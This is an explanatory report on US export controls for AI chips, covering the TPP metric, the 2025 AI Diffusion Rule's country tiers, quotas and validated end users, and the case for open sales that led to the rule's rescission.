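# Tiered and open approaches to exporting AI chips, and what policy reversals do to partner countries

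## How the United States controls AI chips sold abroad

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models, and data centers install them by the thousand. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and the United States government uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have them. Since October 2022, the main aim of these controls has been to keep the chips from China. Policy toward other countries is less settled. Many are neither adversaries of the United States nor among its closest allies, and a chip sold to one of them might end up being used by a Chinese company. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States adopted several different policies to deal with that risk, while governments and companies in Southeast Asia, Brazil, the Gulf, Europe and India were planning data centers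 that depended on those policies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes the item to a new user or a new use within a single foreign country. American law therefore still applies to a chip after its first sale. For example, a data center in Kuala Lumpur may need permission from the U.S. government to resell its servers to a nearby company.

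### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

This report uses Nvidia's H100 as its standard example of an AI chip. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. A finished H100 can go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States, so it seems the United States has no chance to stop it at the border.

The United States controls AI chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip on the control list is covered if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software. It is also covered if it comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of American technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is.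 A major component can be a single essential machine, including testing equipment. The rule applies widely because most advanced chips made anywhere still depend on some American software or technology, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules.

The rule also has a destination condition. The November 2024 version applied when the seller knew the chip was going to a listed country, or to a company with a parent in China or another embargoed country. BIS has since made the scope worldwide, and the rule now in force keeps that scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

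According to Gibson Dunn, BIS has arguably extended its foreign direct product rules well beyond what it can enforce abroad. That seems right for some companies but not for others, because a small reseller with a few dozen servers has much less to lose by defying BIS than a large chip factory that runs on American equipment.

### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

Whether the seller of a chip subject to the regulations needs a license depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. A license requirement bars an item from going to a given place, buyer or use without BIS approval. A license exception lets sellers ship without an individual license if they meet stated conditions. One exception lets sellers ship certain chips of intermediate power to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection.

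When an export requires a license, BIS states in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Case-by-case review commits it to neither. These presumptions often matter more than the license requirement itself, so knowing that a country "needs a license" for AI chips is of little use without knowing which presumption applies.

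In January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and chips of similar or lower power. Sellers still needed a license and had to meet several conditions, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the amount American customers had received. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

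BIS can also approve a data center operator once, in advance, instead of reviewing each shipment. An operator approved this way is called a validated end user. BIS opened the program to foreign data centers in 2024.

The regulations sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, the most important here, contains the countries under an American arms embargo. Gibson Dunn listed 23 of them in January 2025, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela, Cyprus, Haiti and Zimbabwe. The chip rules name Macau separately but treat it the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain partners that the chip rules exempt even if they are also in a D group.

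The controls depend on the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, as well as on geography. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily get around them by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and ordering through it. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, BIS treats the subsidiary much as it would treat the parent, wherever the subsidiary is. The test can also help a buyer, since the rule of November 2026 lets companies with American parents receive chips without a license in some countries where local companies need one.

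### Measuring a chip

To control "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The number is total processing performance, or TPP, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that neural networks repeat a huge number of times. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets usually include that factor already, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. BIS adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

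There is one trap. Many chips can skip some of the multiplications when a model contains a suitable pattern of zeros, a feature called sparsity, and sellers like to advertise the faster rate. Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the more powerful version of the chip. That is the rate with sparsity; without it the values are half, as a note in the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's own computing cluster, makes plain. BIS counts only dense operations, the ones performed without this shortcut. For the H100 that leaves about 989 trillion a second, and

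989 × 16 = 15,824.

Using the advertised rate by mistake would give double that. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones changes almost nothing, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the small difference is rounding. (Where a chip's results do differ by bit length, BIS takes the highest.)

The main threshold since 2023 has been a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. BIS can also add up TPP across chips to measure whole data centers or a year's shipments. The 2026 rule, for example, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s. TPP is a rough measure because it records a theoretical peak and leaves out how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. For that reason, the January 2026 change for China limited memory bandwidth as well as setting a limit of 21,000 TPP.

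### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The first controls came on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and created the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to modernize its military, design nuclear and other weapons, and surveil its citizens.

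A year later BIS closed two gaps. Some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models, so the 2023 rule added the TPP threshold of 4,800 and a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density test covers smaller chips that buyers could otherwise combine to get the same computing power. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. To close this second gap, it extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from the exempt partners, and applied the ultimate-parent test worldwide.

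At the end of 2024, a Malaysian or Brazilian company could generally buy H100s without a license. A company in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, both in group D:4, needed a license but had a presumption of approval. Chinese companies, and their subsidiaries in any of these countries, faced a presumption of denial.

### Selling chips, renting them out and exporting model weights

A foreign company can rent time on American AI chips over the internet instead of buying them, as much of the world does. The chips stay where they are, and only data crosses the border. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, therefore, a Chinese company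 that could not import an H100 could lawfully rent one in a third country.

The November 2026 rule narrows the opening for remote access to AI chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as treating remote access more like physical shipment. The control still applies to the hardware, and chips need a license if they are going to, or already in, a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Renting computing power is not itself covered by the regulations, so Wiley Rein read the rule as narrowing the old position rather than reversing it.

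Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a different kind of export from chips. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own chips, and the file can be copied and sent anywhere in the world immediately. In January 2025 BIS created the first control on weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations, and exempted models whose developers publish the weights. BIS never enforced this control and removed it in November 2026.

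### Four approaches to partner countries

Since January 2025, American officials and their critics have proposed or tried four ways of supplying AI chips to countries other than China. Under tiers with quotas, the government sorts countries into groups and caps how much computing power the middle group may import. Under open sales, American companies sell to partner countries without individual permission or national caps. Under negotiated access, a foreign government or company makes its own agreement with Washington, receiving chips in return for commitments on matters such as security and investment. Under licensing by risk of diversion, sales need a license only where BIS sees a heightened risk that the chips will be passed on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

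- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds and extends the license requirement to more countries.
- January 13, 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into three tiers.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China.
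- February 2026: a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule goes out for interagency review.
- March 13, 2026: the administration withdraws the draft.
- November 19, 2026: the rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

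## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and the case for tiers

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had mostly determined which countries could buy advanced American chips. With the new rule, BIS tried to set how many chips each country could have, and on what conditions. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2025) called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that had grown out of simple restrictions on China and a handful of other countries.

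Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security measures. They never had to, because BIS told its enforcement staff in May not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS therefore never refused a sale because a country had used up its quota, and anyone judging the tiers has only their design to examine.

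### A license requirement for the whole world

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts by requiring a license to send advanced chips anywhere, including Canada and Japan. The requirement covers chips that reach the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, smaller but denser chips (a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92), and computers that contain either. For weaker chips on the control list, BIS kept the older requirement, which covers only the country groups of concern.

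BIS then relaxed much of this through license exceptions and presumptions of approval, more generously for some countries than for others. The regulation uses lists of countries, and the three resulting groups are commonly called "tiers."

BIS restricted sales to Canada and then exempted most of them because it wanted to see where advanced chips were going, who had them and what they were for. It was still worried about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Before the rule, a seller who mistook such a subsidiary in Indonesia for a local company filed nothing, so BIS had no record of the sale to check.

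A universal requirement also gives BIS bargaining power. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm otherwise critical of the rule, points out that BIS could restrict everyone first and then require data center companies to track and report their advanced chips worldwide as a condition of exemption.

### Tier 1

The rule gave its best terms to eighteen partners. Ten are in the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list also includes the United States itself. BIS gave two criteria for inclusion. The government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country must have an "ecosystem" that encourages companies to use advanced AI in the common interest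 of the United States and its allies.

In the White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration promised that "no restrictions apply to chip sales" to these partners. The rule itself was stricter and required a Tier 1 buyer to sign a certification first. Unless BIS agreed otherwise, the buyer could not pass the chips to prohibited users or to any company from outside Tier 1, or rent them to such a company to train a frontier model. One certification covered all later purchases, and the seller had to send it to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

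The exception also depended on the parent company's home country. A German company's data center in Germany qualified, but a Polish company's data center there did not, because Poland was outside Tier 1. The Polish company's supplier would have had to apply for a license.

### The quota for a Tier 2 country

For Tier 3, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS kept the presumption of denial. Tier 2 was everyone else, including Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and more than a hundred others. Each of them could receive 790 million TPP of advanced chips from 2025 through 2027. In H100s that is

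790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900.

BIS evidently started from a round 50,000, the number in the White House fact sheet. License applications had a presumption of approval up to the cap, and BIS would refuse any above it. The cap was a total for the three years, and chips that a country had received before 2025 did not count toward it. Sellers had to attach a purchase order to each application, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's quota without a real customer. A license would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

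The rule does not make clear how to treat an American company building a data center in Brazil. One clause gives the company's license application a presumption of approval because its headquarters is in a Tier 1 country, while another puts the application under Brazil's cap because the chips are going there. BIS seems to have meant the cap to apply. Its published answers to questions, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explain that chips licensed to a company without validated status count against the host country's cap.

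A Tier 2 government could up to double its quota, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning the two countries' export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when BIS published it.

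Small orders needed no license at all. A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, and

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700.

According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this level, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. Orders below this level did not count against the country's quota.

BIS considered these quantities far too small to train the most advanced models, and a rough calculation supports this for 1,700 H100s. Averaging 40 percent of their theoretical peak, they perform about 6.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they would take 4.7 years to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rule's own mark for a frontier model. The full country quota of 49,900 chips could do it in about two months if one developer had them all in a single cluster. In practice many buyers would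 share a country's quota, but the cap alone did not put a model of that size out of reach.

Another weakness of the small-order exception was that its limit applied to each buyer separately. Thirty unrelated companies, each using its full allowance, could have brought 807 million TPP into a country in one year, more than the quota permitted in three years. To limit this, BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, excluded sales through distributors, and required sellers to report shipments of about 200 H100s or more. But a smuggler could still have filed a separate certification for each of thirty shell companies, and BIS would have had to find the connection between them afterward.

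### Validated end users

A data center operator that wanted more chips could apply to the validated end user program, which the rule divided into a national and a universal authorization.

National status was open to companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. A company needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build, and got a separate limit in each. The limit started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose to 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

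These chips did not count against the country's quota, and several validated companies could operate in the same country. The quota of 50,000 H100s therefore did not cap total imports by India or Brazil. Three validated companies in India could have installed a total of 960,000 H100s by 2027, on top of what ordinary buyers imported.

One passage of the rule makes companies from Tier 2 countries eligible for national status only if their government has an arrangement with the United States, while another merely allows BIS to seek assurances from the government first. On the stricter reading, a Brazilian company could have met every security standard and still have had to wait for its government to reach an arrangement. BIS could also revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement.

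Universal status was for companies from Tier 1, including American ones. It let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single authorization, within limits on where they put their chips:

- at most 25 percent of the company's AI computing power in Tier 2 countries;
- at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country;
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

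An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put 250,000 in Tier 2 countries but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would need at least four countries to use its whole allowance. The 70,000 it could install in Malaysia would exceed Malaysia's entire quota but would not count against that quota. Because these limits are percentages, they rise as the company's total number of chips rises. They also tie expansion abroad to expansion at home, since the company would need at least three chips in Tier 1 for every one in a Tier 2 country.

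In return, both kinds of validated company took on a long list of security duties. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, has them in full. Among other things, the company had to:

- meet the American government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, with an outside assessor certifying it every year;
- have no windows in the core server areas, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
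- vet staff with unescorted access for past work for the Chinese government or military, among others;
- eliminate any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies;
- report every six months how many controlled chips it had, and where.

Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the approved country. One method BIS suggested was to measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. If a chip had been moved from Jakarta to Shenzhen, for example, its replies to a server in Jakarta would take longer than expected.

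Validated companies could rent out chips to run existing models, and could offer access to models over the internet. They needed BIS's permission to train a frontier model outside Tier 1 or for a customer from outside it. This left much of the rental market open. A Chinese company could still rent chips abroad for a smaller training run, unless it was, for instance, a military or intelligence customer.

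### The control on model weights

The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, because limits on chips do little good if someone can copy the finished model. BIS set a presumption of denial for companies from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could keep these weights in other countries, except those in Tier 3, if the facility met the security standards.

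The rule explains how to count training operations. For a simple network with *N* weights, training on *D* pieces of data takes about

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training takes six operations per weight for each piece of data, two to compute an answer and four to work out how the weight should change. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are fragments of words. BIS also tried to stop developers from keeping the count low by training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data counted too, as did those used to train the other model if its weights were unpublished.

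The rule also covered foreign models, because BIS treated a data center as a kind of factory and a model's weights as its product. If a French company had trained a frontier model in Paris on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to American export law.

BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. As open models improved, the control would have applied to fewer and fewer closed models without any new decision by BIS.

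### What the quotas mean in newer chips

The country quota had no adjustment of that kind. BIS stated it in TPP so that a country could not get more computing power by buying better chips. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Each B200 therefore counts for more than twice as much of the quota as an H100.

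| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Tier 2 country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Tier 2 country with a government arrangement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 140,700 |

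A country that bought B200s would have had the same total computing power as before in fewer chips, probably with lower electricity bills. Meanwhile, frontier developers were using both better chips and more of them.

### The case for tiers

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months, and produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy. Stolen weights may be impossible to recover, and BIS thought the risk from even one such theft was extreme. Officials can, however, count chips and inspect data centers. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organization RAND, describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. BIS therefore argued for acting before the training run, by influencing where companies build the largest clusters.

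BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion in every foreign location, even with a validated company in an allied country, and thought the danger was greatest with the most advanced models. It therefore wanted frontier training to stay in the United States and close allies. Other countries would be delayed rather than permanently shut out, because BIS set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power it expected a frontier model to need. The delay would give the government time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to work on safeguards, before the largest clusters spread around the world.

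The White House also had an industrial aim, which was to avoid "offshor[ing] this critical technology" and have the world's AI run "on American rails". The market alone might not have achieved this. The CSIS paper argues that cloud companies look for cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives, and that the countries offering these may not be reliably aligned with the United States or easy to insulate from China. Under the rule, an American company with universal status could still build in such a country, but it had to keep half of its computing power in the United States.

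Supporters also saw the rule as a way to get security commitments in return for chips. Before 2025, a Malaysian company could generally buy as many H100s as it could afford without promising the United States anything about guards, staff or customers. Under the rule, it could still buy modest amounts but had to accept the security duties to build on a large scale. BIS said the country quotas were partly meant to encourage companies to seek validated status. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the market for the most powerful AI systems.

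This argument depends on how badly buyers want American chips. A government that can get enough chips elsewhere has less reason to accept American guards and audits, but in early 2025 buyers had few good alternatives.

The last part of the case concerns China's use of third countries, and here quotas have a real advantage over ordinary licensing. A licensing officer has to pick out the dishonest buyer from a pile of applications that all look respectable. A quota limits the damage when the officer fails, because a country that has received 50,000 chips cannot pass on 200,000. A general quota also leaves smugglers fewer places to go. If BIS restricts only Malaysia, they can move to Indonesia, but under the rule they would have found the same limits there. (The small-order exception, with its limit per buyer, weakens both points.)

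*Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a statement by the American AI developer Anthropic, supported the rule. In its comment to BIS, Anthropic argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a decisive advantage, and that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stood to gain from limits on their chip supply. Whether it was right about timing is a separate question that depends on how many chips were actually reaching China this way.

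These aims conflict somewhat, because keeping frontier AI in the United States calls for fewer chips abroad, while having the world's AI run on American technology calls for more. According to the CSIS paper, American and allied companies have to expand overseas, but every new data center there is another possible route for diversion. BIS allowed a great many chips abroad but reserved most of the growth for companies it had vetted. This compromise is coherent and explains much of the rule's complexity.

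### Where to draw the line between Tier 1 and Tier 2

The list of Tier 1 countries was the easiest part of the rule to attack. It left out 17 of the 27 European Union members, including Poland and Portugal, which are American allies in NATO. Rhodium Group objected that the rule fractured the EU's internal market, within which goods and companies move freely. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized the tiers more broadly, describing the 18 Tier 1 countries as explicitly aligned with Washington's China policy and calling the system "a new, two-tiered world order" that would probably fail and might backfire.

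BIS's two criteria do not settle such complaints. Outsiders can examine a country's measures against diversion, but it is hard to say what would show that a country has the right "ecosystem", and BIS published no scores. The rule also has no procedure for a country to qualify for Tier 1, and a government arrangement could at most double the quota.

A defender of the rule can reply that any line will leave someone just outside it, and that what matters is how much this hurts them. A Polish hospital could still buy 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A Polish cloud company could apply for national validated status, and American cloud companies could build in Warsaw.

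That is a good answer for most users, but a poor one for a Polish company that wants to compete with a German one. The German company could build across most of the world with a single authorization, while the Polish company would need a separate authorization for each country, each with its own limit. As a validated company, it also could not train a frontier model in Warsaw without special permission, however much it spent on security.

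Every Tier 2 country also had the same quota, so Malta's was as large as India's. BIS called these quotas uniform defaults. Using one number meant BIS didn't have to rank more than a hundred countries, and validated companies could in principle have supplied most of what a large market needed. But India would then have depended on BIS approving particular companies in a way that Malta would not.

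### Quotas that fall behind

Rhodium Group also warned that the quotas might become obsolete. By BIS's own figures, a country's quota of 49,900 H100s would have fallen from about 40 percent of a frontier cluster in early 2025 to about 16 percent in 2026. These estimates come from the limits for national validated end users, which run about a year behind the frontier. The limit of 120,000 H100s for early 2026 therefore indicates what BIS expected a frontier model to need in early 2025, and the 2027 limit of 320,000 gives a similar estimate for 2026.

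BIS intended part of this. It wanted frontier clusters to be in Tier 1 and large builders elsewhere to become validated, and a fixed quota served both purposes as the frontier moved. It also promised to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It named no figures beyond 2027 because it could not predict how the industry would develop. That caution looks sensible given how much has changed since. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

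A fixed quota can also become looser over time. According to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The same 790 million TPP would therefore train a more capable model in 2027 than in 2025. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, a comment to BIS from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, urged the bureau to account for algorithmic progress when it updated its rules. It also questioned the rule's focus on the first stage of training, since developers use large amounts of computing power for other work too.

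Over time, a fixed quota becomes too small for a country that wants to keep up with the frontier and too large for an official worried about a particular dangerous capability. Reviewers would have had to decide each year whether to raise or lower it. The rule gives no formula for that decision, and chip companies would have lobbied the reviewers each time.

### Could BIS have run it?

Ken Glueck, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), called the planned rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad" a week before it came out. He was not neutral, as he was an executive at Oracle, an American company that rents out computing power. He also joked that a regulation's harm can be measured by its new acronyms. The rule's new acronyms include AIA, ACM and LPP for the license exceptions and UVEU and NVEU for the validated companies.

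Gibson Dunn described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process. Most of its complexity came from provisions meant to make it easier for some buyers to get chips. One provision, for example, covered companies that manufacture or store chips, so that the quotas would not disrupt supply chains. BIS expected the exceptions to keep ordinary sales out of the licensing system. It also planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and a single approval would then cover data centers in many countries.

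BIS estimated that the rule would bring in only 800 more submissions. It allowed 29.6 minutes for each license application, so companies would spend less than 400 hours on paperwork even if all 800 were license applications. That estimate leaves out the work of BIS's own staff, who would have had to investigate the applicants' owners and customers, and it probably doesn't include the cost of bringing a data center up to FedRAMP High.

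Most of the government's work would have come after the approvals. BIS would have had to track quotas for more than a hundred countries, check six-monthly chip counts and inspect data centers abroad, while American diplomats negotiated with any government that wanted a larger quota. BIS would have needed money from Congress to hire inspectors, since the rule itself could not provide it. An understaffed BIS could still have enforced the country quotas on licensed sales, because that mainly requires adding up licenses. It would have had much more trouble with the small orders and the promises of validated companies, and those covered most of the chips that the rule would have let into Tier 2.

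BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its quota each country had used. It last updated the dashboard on January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

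## The case for selling freely to partner countries

Nvidia and Oracle opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from the start, and within four months the new Trump administration had taken their side. They wanted American companies to sell as many chips as they could to nearly every country outside the arms-embargoed group, with no national quotas. Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, urged the government to let American firms "flood the global market" and so deprive their Chinese competitors of customers. He accepted controls on China itself but disagreed with the Biden administration about sales to other countries. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, held the same position and became the policy's best-known advocate in government. He opposed selling China the best American chips, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

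### Market share, standards and revenue

Sacks believed that technology companies win by getting people everywhere to use their products. According to MeriTalk, he complained that diffusion had become "a dirty word". He wanted American technology to become the world's standard while China was still behind.

The argument is that a customer's first chip purchase can decide several later ones. Suppose a bank in Jakarta trains a fraud-detection model on Nvidia chips in 2025. Its engineers write the software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and reuse code others have written for the same chips. Two years later the bank needs more computing power, and the Chinese company Huawei offers it a discount. Switching would mean rewriting and retesting much of the software, so the bank buys from Nvidia again. Local universities then teach CUDA because employers want it, and the next bank finds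 it easier to hire people who know Nvidia's chips than people who know Huawei's.

Sacks warned that if the United States restricted sales too much, Huawei could take Nvidia's place, and Americans might one day find that "Huawei is everywhere when we used to have the market to ourselves", as Tom's Hardware quoted him. He told an industry audience in June 2025 that the United States will have lost if Huawei has 80 percent of the world market in five years, according to CIO Dive.

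Customers' reluctance to switch is a reason to sell early, but it also makes a quota less dangerous than Sacks feared. A bank that is reluctant to leave Nvidia for a discount probably won't leave over a late order. The risk is greater with buyers who have not yet chosen a supplier, such as a government planning its first large data center, but they can turn to Huawei only if it has enough chips to sell.

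Sales also pay for research. A chip company bears most of the cost of a new design before it sells any chips, so a larger market lets it spend more on the next design. Glueck applied this argument to China, writing that countries that could not get American chips would bring Chinese manufacturers so much money that Beijing would no longer need to subsidize them directly. He conceded that Chinese chips were inferior for the time being, but thought buyers could make up for it by using more of them.

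In his January post, Glueck put the loss to American firms at 80 percent of the global chip market. That figure is hard to believe, because BIS did not cap sales within the United States or most purchases by companies from Tier 1 countries.

### Allies in the second tier

Glueck thought the country lists were arbitrary as well as restrictive. BIS had put Israel in the same group as Yemen. It had also dropped Switzerland and Poland from the top group between a leaked draft and the final rule, and he could not see what either had done to deserve it. A government grouped with Yemen may resent the United States even if its companies never reach the quota.

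This is a good objection to the list, but it does not show that every list would be bad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers after the Trump administration had said it would rewrite the rule. It wanted better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, and stronger measures against smuggling. Better treatment would have satisfied some of the offended governments, but it would have made the rest more aware of their lower rank.

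Glueck also attacked the percentage limits on American cloud companies. He divided the 25 percent allowed in all of Tier 2 by the 7 percent allowed in any one country, got about 3.6 countries, and concluded that most of the world would get no chips from these companies. But 7 percent was a maximum, and a company could have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries.

His better complaint about percentages was that a company could install more chips in Malaysia if it installed more in the United States, even for video games. Whether a given number of chips in Malaysia is dangerous doesn't depend on how many the company has bought for Texas. BIS could have answered that it wanted to preserve the American share of computing power. A percentage makes sense for that purpose, but much less sense as a safeguard against diversion.

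### Policing diversion buyer by buyer

In Riyadh in May 2025, Sacks said the United States could manage the security risks without blocking the global spread of its chips, Reuters reported. He thought smuggling was easy to detect because advanced chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. "They don't walk out doors," he said, according to PC Gamer, adding that an inspector could check that the racks were still in place.

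Glueck's version relied on American cloud companies, which own the chips they rent out, know where they are, and watch them closely because the chips earn money. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model also uses too much electricity to hide. He therefore wanted BIS to find out who controlled the few very large clusters and who their customers were, and to restrict dangerous uses such as designing weapons of mass destruction. BIS would not need to monitor hospitals or banks.

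That would have spared many harmless buyers the paperwork. It works best for chips that American cloud companies own, and less well for those owned by local dealers, who can resell ordinary eight-chip servers a few at a time. A Chinese company could also use a two-ton rack over the internet for years without Sacks's inspector noticing, because the rack would never leave its approved building in Kuala Lumpur.

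### Why Commerce abandoned the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The department argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". A BIS spokesperson told MeriTalk that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

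The department did not estimate how much the rule would have reduced sales or innovation, and it did not answer the Biden administration's argument about the theft of frontier models. It promised a replacement rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, spoke of sharing technology with "trusted" countries while keeping it from adversaries. The controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, so Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries still needed a license in every country.

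BIS also issued three pieces of guidance on the day of the announcement, which the law firm Steptoe summarized:

- Certain advanced Chinese chips were probably made in violation of American export controls, so a company anywhere in the world that buys or uses them risks penalties.
- A seller may need a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to train models for a company with headquarters in China, where the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
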